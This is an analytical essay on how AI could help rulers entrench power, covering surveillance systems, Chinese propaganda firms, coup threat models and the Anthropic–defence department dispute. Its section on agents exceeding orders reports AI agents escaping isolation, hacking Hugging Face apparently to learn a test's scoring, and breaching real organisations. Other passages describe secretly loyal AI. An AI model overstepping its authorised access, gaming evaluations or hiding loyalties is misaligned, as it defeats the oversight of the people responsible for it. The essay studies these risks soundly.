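Sania and colleagues found that democracies and autocracies share many of the features that help a government control people, including the merging of separate databases and safeguards that users could ignore. They had expected the two to differ clearly.

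Russia's Sfera system shows how a centralised tool can escape oversight. The authorities introduced it as a convenient way to pay metro fares, but it also drew on passport and public service records. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Some past protesters said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest was planned. Few people inside a centrally run system can refuse to cooperate, and in this case the law also exempted the police from the usual limits.

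Flock Safety's number-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens who install them own the data. These customers don't get the legal training that police officers do. Some share data informally with the police, which can help federal agencies get round state laws on how the data is used. The company cannot detect when a user abuses the system.

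Nobody is clearly responsible for a network like this, so critics have no single official to sue or vote out, and regulators have found it hard to control. A leader could also use it to track opponents without asking a legislature to pay for cameras, because they are already in place. The study does not report that any American leader has done this.

The similarity between regimes partly reflects how Sania and colleagues designed the comparison. They looked for features that enable control and postponed studying features that restrain it. They also chose systems with enough public information in English, which excludes the most secret ones. Six cases cannot show how common any of these problems are.

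The response to the flaws does seem to depend on the country. Outside evaluators tested the British vans and SlimmeCheck. In tests, SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged people with non-Dutch and non-Western nationalities more often than others. Amsterdam's officials then shut it down, citing figures that showed it performed worse than the system it was meant to replace. No comparable outside evaluation of the Xinjiang system is public.

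Investigators have made public more technical detail about the Xinjiang surveillance system than about Flock Safety's, because American companies can keep such details as trade secrets. Citizens of a country with courts and a free press can therefore still know very little about the software used to watch them.

### What China's opinion-management firms sell

In 2016, China's central government made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbursts of online anger. Officials who let one escalate can damage their careers. According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), this created a large market among courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices for software that monitors social media and warns them early of criticism. Many firms compete for the work, and some of the biggest belong to state media organisations.

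The same firms sell tools for steering a discussion. One product, Army Dog, lets a manager hand out talking points to online commentators, coordinate when they post and track their work. People still do most of the work in these systems, which the sellers call "smart". A rival product's three main features monitor staff, simplify their tasks and evaluate their performance. The Communist Youth League also organises about 20 million part-time volunteers to post comments. At least until recently, then, online propaganda in China still depended heavily on people's cooperation.

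Language models could change that. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (TechCrunch, 2025) describes a database, found on an unsecured server, of 133,000 texts prepared for a language model to sort by political sensitivity. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers. Ten years earlier, King, Pan and Roberts had found that censors mostly tolerated such complaints. But flagged posts are not necessarily deleted, and officials might only want to know about the complaints. It is not known who built the system or how accurate it was.

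### GoLaxy: what it claimed and what it did

The most detailed leak concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal documents, which Goldstein and Benson published in *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy advertises data gathering and analysis of public sentiment. According to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, it privately claimed that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, could also reshape public opinion for the Chinese government by targeting individual social media users.

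The best-supported claim about GoLaxy is that it collected data on people. Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. Its database on Taiwan held about 23 million household records and profiles of 170 politicians, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The politicians' profiles covered their party, career, education and religion (Taipei Times, 2026).

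There is weaker evidence that it ran campaigns. The AI Incident Database (2025) lists three, all of them only reported or alleged:

- In 2020 GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong to counter opposition to the new national security law.
- In 2022 and 2023 it used fake Facebook accounts to spread praise for China's Covid policy.
- Before Taiwan's election in January 2024 it recommended messages to weaken the governing Democratic Progressive Party.

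In a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), Goldstein and Benson described GoLaxy as already conducting AI propaganda operations. *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), from their own university, Vanderbilt, was more cautious, saying the company had "apparently deployed" such campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found that they were at an early stage of development and saw no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. Ohlberg concludes that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing.

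Nobody has shown that GoLaxy changed anyone's mind. The Democratic Progressive Party won Taiwan's presidency in 2024 but lost its majority in the legislature, and both results had many possible causes. A company that sells propaganda also has a reason to exaggerate its abilities to customers. It is unclear how closely the government directs the company, since nobody has publicly confirmed direct control.

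OpenAI has better evidence of everyday use, because it can see what people ask its models to do. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the company's investigators found Chinese propagandists using ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments. This was fairly ordinary office work, and again no one has measured its effect on readers.

AI may help such operations more abroad than at home. China has millions of people who can post comments in Chinese, but far fewer who can argue convincingly in other languages. Ohlberg expects language models to ease that shortage. But persuading foreign audiences does less to keep a ruler in power than quieting critics at home, where the state can censor and already has plenty of commentators.

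### Why AI can leave a ruler badly informed

The propagandists whom OpenAI caught had also used ChatGPT to write performance reviews for their bosses. That should worry the bosses, who need to know whether the work is any good, because a chatbot can easily make a failed campaign sound like a success.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a broader version of this argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). Democratic leaders learn about their mistakes from elections, journalists and open argument. An autocrat who has suppressed these sources may hope to replace them with AI, but the AI learns from data that frightened citizens and ambitious officials have distorted. It may return the ruler's own assumptions in a form that looks scientific, which could make the ruler more confident but no better informed.

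The Xinjiang system gives some support to this. Officials use it to record religious behaviour, such as donating to a mosque, and Sania and colleagues found that fairly simple rules then determine whom the police detain. If the rules treat ordinary religious practice as a sign of danger, the system will flag many people as dangerous, and a leader who trusts its reports will see a reason to continue the detentions. But a government that mainly wants to intimidate a minority may not care whether the reports are accurate.

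An AI censor learns what to remove by training on examples of what people write. Under heavy repression, people stop writing the most revealing things, so the AI has less to learn from. Using data on Chinese censorship, the political scientist Eddie Yang found in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* that AI censors became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. They did worst in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they really thought.

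More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped. A censor can learn from what Chinese speakers write in places where they can write freely. This gives an autocrat a reason to want a free internet elsewhere. It also limits how much Yang's result protects citizens, because a state that can copy foreign text or use a foreign model can avoid some of the damage from its own censorship.

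Language models could mislead officials too. An official who relied on a model like the one Waight and colleagues trained on state-scripted articles would mostly get the government's own view. But that experiment measured the model's answers, and nobody has yet measured whether officials who use slanted models make worse decisions.

People can hide their opinions more easily than their faces, so Yang's finding is compatible with the results on facial recognition. AI may therefore be more useful for finding a known protester than for learning why people are angry. A ruler with excellent cameras and poor information about public opinion could stop many small protests and still be surprised by a large one.

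### Using AI to check officials

The same kind of prediction can help citizens and auditors watch the government. Brazil has audited randomly chosen municipalities for corruption since 2003, which gives researchers a reliable record of where auditors found it. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (2025), Ash, Galletta and Giommoni trained a model to predict the auditors' findings from municipal budgets. They estimated that using its predictions to choose where to audit would uncover almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as choosing at random, with the same number of audits.

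The gain was simulated using past audits, so it could be smaller in practice. Mayors who knew how the model worked might learn to make their budgets look normal. The model also benefited from random audits, which kept auditors' choices about whom to investigate from biasing the training data. Autocracies often lack this kind of data.

Random selection also protects against political abuse, because an opposition mayor can see that a lottery chose his town. A government that replaced the lottery with a secret model could send auditors mainly to its opponents and blame the software. Publishing the model would make that harder but would also help corrupt mayors evade it. A sensible compromise might be to let an independent audit office run the model and keep choosing some towns at random, so outsiders could check whether the model's choices were fair.

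## Arguments that capable AI would free rulers from depending on people

In China, propaganda firms still need people to post comments, and police officers still have to act when a camera recognises a face. Some researchers expect more capable AI to take over this kind of work. Rulers would then have less to fear from officials who refuse orders, workers who strike and employees who leak.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest version of this argument in their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as political strategy, public administration and hacking. In April 2025 they wrote that such AI was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

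### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An official who receives an order from a president has a conscience, a reputation and a duty to obey the law. An AI workforce with a *singular loyalty* would have none of these competing commitments, because it would be built to obey one leader above the law or the institution it works in.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect this to happen automatically, since the public will probably want official AI systems to follow the law. But even leaders with no plan to seize power have everyday reasons to prefer obedient systems, and some have enough authority to insist on them. Designers will also struggle to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war or a pandemic, a government may start using the systems before anyone has settled that question. In one of their invented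 scenarios, a popular president orders AI with only minimal legal checks for the whole executive branch. Some officials resign in protest, and the courts let the plan go ahead.

An AI system with a *secret loyalty* would appear neutral while serving one person or group. Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the most likely culprits because their companies train the systems. If AI later does most AI development, one compromised system could build the same loyalty into its successors, and governments might buy them without knowing about it. Today's deliberately deceptive models are crude and easy to catch, but nobody knows whether detection will keep up.

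*Exclusive access* means a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs could leave only one or two companies able to compete, or a government could merge them into a single project for security reasons. Within a company, executives might restrict the most dangerous models to a few staff but exempt themselves. A leader with exclusive access could get better advice than any opponent, even if no ministry used AI.

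### How an elected leader could use obedient AI

In Forethought's most alarming scenarios, machines carry out a military coup that soldiers would refuse to take part in, but a leader could also weaken democratic checks with AI that only does office work.

Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. A tax office that can audit only 200 businesses a year has to drop some ordinary fraud cases to harass newspapers. With cheap AI labour it could do both, and the ordinary cases would help disguise the political ones. Forethought warns of this kind of selective enforcement, along with wider surveillance.

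Obedient AI could also replace staff who use their own judgement, refuse orders or blow the whistle. An obedient AI bookkeeper, for example, would not have taken Montesinos's tape. Replacing staff would matter most in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions. Orbán could fill such bodies with loyalists, but loyalists sometimes change sides, as Magyar did.

It is harder to judge how much rulers would gain from AI's help with political strategy. AI might find legal loopholes, suggest alliances and plan how to remove checks on power in steps that each look innocent. Orbán's advisers did all of this without AI, and Forethought accepts that it is unclear how much better than people AI will become at strategy. Leaders with poor advisers would probably gain more. The best advice for President Yoon of South Korea, for example, would have been not to declare martial law.

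### Five ways AI could strengthen an American president

Rozenshtein (2025) makes a related argument about the American presidency in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He is a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division. He thinks that today's AI tools, or those that will exist within a few years, are powerful enough to cause the problem. He can assume less capable AI than Forethought does because much of his argument concerns AI that monitors and directs officials without replacing them.

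Rozenshtein starts with emergencies. American presidents gain wide powers in an emergency, and courts have usually let them use those powers. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when he spoke in October 2025. In the past, wars and crises eventually ended. If AI lets foreign attackers probe power grids and banks constantly, the emergency might never end, and the surveillance the government sets up after one attack would still be in place for the next. But courts do not always defer. One of Rozenshtein's examples is President Trump's use of an emergency law to impose tariffs, and the Supreme Court has since ruled against him on tariffs.

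AI could also allow governments to enforce every law in full. No government can prosecute every offence, so legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will overlook minor cases. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and opens a case against each of them. The president could say that he was only carrying out the laws that Congress had passed. But full enforcement also punishes supporters, so selective enforcement is more useful to a ruler trying to stay in power. A system that detects every offence makes selective enforcement easier, because if everyone has broken some rule, the government can choose whom to prosecute.

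Rozenshtein calls his third mechanism information dominance. The First Amendment does not limit what the US government says or how often it says it. During a scandal, a president could use AI to flood the country with messages tailored to each citizen. Rozenshtein cites GoLaxy as an existing model, but there is little public evidence that it ran effective campaigns. Experiments also suggest that tailoring a message does little to make it more persuasive. This mechanism is therefore the least convincing of the five, unless the president can also get social media companies to hide opposing views, as happens in Rozenshtein's scenario.

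Secrecy is a stronger concern. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls AI in national security a "double black box", because even its makers cannot fully explain its decisions and secrecy laws stop outsiders from examining them. In Rozenshtein's example, an American system detects a foreign intrusion at 3:47 a.m. and disables part of the other country's military networks within three minutes. An officer hears about it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day, when it is on the news. This weakens Congress, but the president did not make the decision either, so AI can take power from a legislature without giving it to the leader.

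Central control of officials is the most important mechanism because it would let a president use the other powers in every agency at once. The US executive branch has nearly three million employees, and Rozenshtein thinks even a hard-working president can follow only 20 or 30 issues. He suggests that a White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo. The model would generate a presidential "opinion" even on matters the president had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic food labels.

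The Trump administration took a small step in this direction in early 2025, when its cost-cutting office, DOGE, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email inviting them to resign. The same software could search all their work messages for signs of disloyalty. Meta could not prevent this, because anyone can download Llama.

### Is tighter control of officials undemocratic?

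Supporters of the unitary executive theory, who want the president to control the whole executive branch, can reasonably reply that civil servants who quietly delay an elected president's lawful policies are overruling the voters. AI that faithfully carried out those policies, they argue, would give voters more of what they chose. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) partly agree in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. They list greater responsiveness to voters as a possible benefit, and they do not want to keep AI out of government.

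Rozenshtein argues that slow, argumentative officials may help protect a country from tyranny. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that American officials are legally protected from punishment at work if they refuse to break the law, and that those who do break it may face prosecution under a later president. Neither incentive applies to an AI system. Conscientious employees also helped expose the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, whereas governments will design their AI to keep secrets. Fast, coordinated AI systems could also complete an unlawful operation before a court could stop it.

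The democratic reply is strongest for ordinary policy, such as how quickly to issue drilling permits. It is much weaker for elections, courts and audits, because a president who controls those can prevent voters from reversing their choice. It also fails to justify decisions that a model infers from a president's old speeches, because neither the voters nor the president made them.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

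Rulers need citizens as well as officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states built schools and extended political rights largely because they needed skilled workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers. If AI produced most of the economy's output and tax revenue, governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. This could happen gradually, without anyone planning to seize power.

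Their historical comparison is with *rentier states*, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes. A government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay no tax are less involved in politics. Forethought makes the same comparison.

Citizens have more bargaining power when they supply more of a state's revenue. If they supply 90 percent, for example, a strike that stops a fifth of their payments costs the state 18 percent of its income. If they supply only 10 percent, the same strike costs it 2 percent, which a government could probably ignore.

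Oil does not determine a country's politics. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades while it was a major oil exporter. Weak institutions may also explain why some countries came to depend on oil. A new source of revenue is therefore probably most dangerous where leaders already face few checks. But oil states still need people to run the ministries and staff the army, while AI could reduce a ruler's need for both taxpayers and officials.

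Even if AI made rulers safe from the public, they might decide very little themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain what they mean.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out political conflict. He argues that in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, each change reinforces the next and nothing provokes enough resistance to slow the process. People also react to what they expect AI to do, so major social conflict could begin well before AI had replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think companies that grow rich from AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but not to expect citizens to win. Their chances would be best early on,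 while the state still needed their work and taxes.

It is also unclear whether a ruler who no longer needed people would treat them better or worse. In Guriev and Treisman's model, a leader who can afford enough police to make revolt pointless prefers policing to persuasion. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that leaders who are certain to stay in power would have less reason to silence or torture their critics, but does not find it very convincing. Either way, citizens would have to rely on the ruler's goodwill.

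### How company leaders could gain such power

AI could also shift power from governments to AI companies. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government getting most of its revenue from AI companies might put those companies' interests ahead of voters'. The companies' products could give officials and citizens slightly biased advice. Their lobbyists could use AI to persuade each legislator individually, including by offering help at the next election.

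In one invented scenario, executives of a company called Apex AI sit on the council that runs national AI development, and Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal does not advance.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson compares company leaders with heads of state. Company leaders have exclusive access to capable AI from the start, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in a company's work to get it. But a company that built loyalty to itself into a government's systems would have to hide it, and the plan would collapse if somebody discovered it five years later with a better test. A president can openly demand obedient systems and offer a legal justification.

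Company leaders also lack courts, police and the authority to issue binding orders, so they would probably find it easier to gain power through a government than to replace one. 80,000 Hours describes a more extreme route, in which one company becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. That is very far from the situation today, when no company earns even 1 percent of world output.

For now, leaders of AI companies also depend on engineers who can resign or talk to journalists. If AI took over AI research, a chief executive would need far fewer of them. The company could then lose its internal checks before any government had automated a ministry.

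### How much difference refusals make

A ruler could make an unlawful order more likely to succeed by replacing officials who might refuse it with AI. Suppose the order needs 20 officials, all of them must comply, and each independently refuses with probability 0.05. The order succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. If AI that never refuses replaces 16 of the officials, only four people can stop the order, and it succeeds with probability 0.95⁴, or 81 percent.

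These numbers are invented, and the result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Success with 20 officials | Success with 4 officials and 16 AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide independently, and AI always obeys | 36% | 81% |
| Officials tend to refuse the same orders | 74% | 88% |
| The ruler can replace each official who refuses, once | 95% | 99% |
| Each AI system independently fails 2% of the time | 36% | 59% |

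Real officials do not decide independently, because they follow the same news and watch what their colleagues do. In the second row of the table, nine orders in ten look routine, and each official refuses these 1 percent of the time. The tenth looks outrageous, and each official refuses it 41 percent of the time. The average refusal rate is still 5 percent, but AI now adds only 14 percentage points to the ruler's overall chance of success. Outrageous orders usually fail even with AI, because they get past four people only 12 percent of the time and almost never get past 20.

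Refusals also matter less if the ruler has time to find someone else. If each job has one substitute, who is as likely to refuse as the original official, an order that needs 20 people is carried out 95 percent of the time. A ministry can replace a tax inspector who refuses the following week, but Yoon had only a few hours, so the officers who held back in Seoul had far more influence.

The AI systems might not be independent either, since 16 copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse. Sixteen people all comply only 44 percent of the time, so a ruler would still gain from using the copies instead unless the model refused more than 56 percent of the time. Even the strictest model in *PowerBench* refused far less often than that, though most of the test's requests were milder than an order to break the law.

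Some orders can succeed with only a little cooperation. Davidson told AXRP that in a constitutional crisis, loyalty from 10 percent of the AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing. The same is true of human officials. If any two of the 20 can carry out an order and the rest stand aside, it succeeds 93 percent of the time, even if each official has an 80 percent chance of refusing. A ruler in that position has little need for AI. Refusal is a strong check only when a task needs many people or when those who object try to stop it.

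### Which routes are really new

Most of the ways in which AI could help a ruler are cheaper versions of something rulers already do.

| Route | Earlier version | What AI could change | Old or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective enforcement | Tax raids and minor criminal charges | Each case takes much less work | Old, but cheaper |
| Propaganda | State television | The government can converse with millions of people | Old, but cheaper |
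| Legal strategy | Orbán's constitutional changes | Leaders without skilled lawyers can use it | Old, but cheaper |
| Emergency powers | Wars and terrorist attacks | Emergencies may become permanent | Old, but easier to justify |
| Revenue that does not come from citizens | Oil | Countries without oil can have it | Old, but more widespread |
| Singular loyalty | Party loyalists | Staff cannot resign, leak or change sides | New |
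| Secret loyalty | Spies | One hidden loyalty can spread across many offices | New |
| A model of the leader's preferences | Political appointees | One person's views shape millions of decisions | New |

A ruler who uses AI to make propaganda or legal work cheaper still needs other people to cooperate. AI that is loyal only to the ruler, secretly loyal to the ruler, or able to model the ruler's preferences would give people fewer chances to refuse. These possibilities are much more speculative because no government has yet run a large part of its administration with AI that obeys a single leader, whereas decades of case records show how tax raids and emergency powers work.

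### What AI agents can do now

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long tasks would take skilled people, then finds the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this was under four minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

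Agents are also improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of the tasks agents can complete 80 percent of the time doubles about every four months.

However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a government would not keep a civil servant who succeeded only half the time. An AI agent that fails at its task can prevent an order from being carried out, just as an official who refuses can. If a plan required five tasks, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and nobody checked the work, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time. A government could have people check the results and redo the failed tasks, but it would then still depend on those people.

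Even the companies that build the best agents supervise them closely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

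Today's agents can therefore probably do much of the sorting, drafting and monitoring that Rozenshtein describes. Forethought's argument requires AI that can run a ministry without supervision, which today's agents cannot yet do.

### Slow adoption, rival suppliers and opponents with AI

Governments are slow to adopt new software. In May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the best AI systems had not yet fundamentally changed how the US executive branch works. Rozenshtein reports that the number of federal uses of generative AI grew ninefold in a year, but a count of uses does not show how much officials rely on them. Slow adoption gives legislatures time to prepare. But a leader who wanted obedience could start by automating the few offices most likely to refuse orders, and would not have to automate the whole government.

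Competition between AI companies offers some protection against secret loyalties. Forethought points out that a government that buys from several companies can use one company's systems to monitor another's. Competition offers much less protection against a leader who openly wants obedient AI, because that leader can buy from the least scrupulous company or download a free model.

A ruler who replaces officials with AI becomes dependent on whoever supplies it. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies, and cites a Palantir executive's 2021 statement that the company wanted to become the US government's "central operating system". A president who angered the government's only AI supplier could lose the use of the whole administration at once, rather than face the scattered resistance that would come from angering three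 million employees.

Still, a government can fine a company or take it over, as happened to NTV in Russia, and it can run some models on its own computers. Veitch argues that autonomous AI is escaping legal control altogether, but that seems premature because courts can still punish the companies and officials who use it.

Opponents can use AI as well. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised this objection, Davidson replied that the opposition's AI would lack official authority. It could analyse a decree and recommend a response, but it could not take a ministry's decisions or replace the software on the government's machines. This is a good answer for a government that already controls every important institution. But the rulers in Peru, Hungary and South Korea fell because some institution was still outside their control. AI could help opponents a great deal while they still have an honest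 vote count, an independent court or a free television channel.

### Agents that exceed their orders

The idea of a perfectly obedient workforce also assumes that AI does what its users want, and events in 2026 made that harder to believe. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly, it seems, to find out how the test's scoring worked.

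Anthropic had similar problems. Its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

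None of these agents worked for a ruler, and the Anthropic break-ins happened partly because people had set up the tests wrongly. But the incidents show that an AI official might never refuse an order and still cause trouble by going beyond it, a danger the refusal calculation leaves out.

That would be a particular problem for rulers who avoid open violence, because their methods depend on restraint and deniability. A tax audit of a critical newspaper works because it looks routine. An AI agent told to pressure the newspaper might instead hack its computers and leave evidence leading back to the president's office.

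80,000 Hours suggests that some power-seekers may avoid using AI for fear that it will turn on them. But that fear deters only leaders who recognise the danger. As Davidson told AXRP, a president who wrongly trusted his AI systems could still use them to seize power before losing it to them. The fear would also weaken as agents became more reliable. AI companies are trying to make agents stay within their instructions, which would make them more useful to rulers as well as safer for users such as hospitals.

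## What could stop AI from being used to entrench power

Limits on how governments use AI have to come from somebody other than the ruler. Companies can write them into contracts, legislatures can pass laws, auditors can examine records, and citizens can keep their own AI systems and private communication channels. How well any of these works depends largely on who can cancel it.

### What Anthropic and the defence department wanted

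The best test of a contractual limit so far is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The lawsuits made public many of both sides' emails, memos and statements, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes them at length in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

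American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for a new contract that would let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

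Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control, which could stop being true as the technology improves. On surveillance, he argued instead that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers, and AI could combine the data into a profile of almost anyone. If the law allows that, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection.

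The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

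Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, had a more practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to its rules. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. A commander who heard both accounts might reasonably doubt the software would work when needed. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei had already told the department he had no objection to the operation.

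Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei (2026) refused, and pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks.

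The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

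| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court struck the designation down | The designation stands |

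Both courts had to consider how much control Anthropic had over the department's systems. The California court found that the restrictions existed only as written terms. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that the company could interfere with deployed models.

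The appeals court still found a risk, because the department will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic trains each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, whatever the motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court relied partly on a case in which Claude had refused to answer government researchers. The researchers, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

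This reasoning applies to much more than contracts. If training a model to refuse something can make its developer a security risk, the government could exclude a company for training its models to make the refusals that their specifications call for. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

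Seventeen former national security officials have made a similar argument in support of a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that the decision "came first, with rationales supplied after the fact". Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The court has not yet announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the department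 can keep Claude out of its contracts.

### Did the contract hold?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but nobody has shown that they ever prevented an act of surveillance or an autonomous attack. The Pentagon sought another supplier, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of its break with Anthropic.

Refusing was also too risky for most suppliers. Anthropic told the California court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It could afford to fight, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces a CNBC interview from the following day in which Michael still called the company a risk and said the department was not using Claude for "war activities". According to the same account, the military had relied on Claude during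 the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so replacing a supplier takes time even after the government has denounced it.

A contract therefore seems to work mainly by alerting people outside the deal. A company's refusal turned the department's demand into a public controversy, which gave Congress and the courts something to examine. A supplier that quietly agreed would not have alerted anyone.

### Should a company be able to bind an elected government?

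Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. A company that forbids mass surveillance could later forbid something most voters want, or change its terms to suit its own business. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product. He accepts that such a company may criticise the government or refuse to do business with it.

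Anthropic's defenders can answer that a contract binds only those who sign it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A refusal to sell is hardly a veto when the government can buy from competitors. It would be much closer to a veto if only one company made something essential to the state, and the government's complaint would then be strong.

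Punishing a company for refusing is a separate matter. Hegseth's order to contractors covered business unrelated to the military, and the California court found he had no authority to issue it. A government that can threaten a company's other customers can get almost any term it wants from that company. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the appeals court's reading may allow a law associated with compromised suppliers to be used against American companies whose restrictions the government dislikes.

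Each side's argument also has a weakness. "All lawful uses" is less neutral than it sounds, because the administration's own lawyers make the initial decision about what is lawful. Anthropic's two restrictions may be wise, but voters did not choose them. Both weaknesses are reasons for a legislature to set the rules on surveillance and weapons. Until it does, a company's right to refuse is a useful stopgap, as long as the government can buy elsewhere and cannot punish the refusal.

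### AI that follows the law

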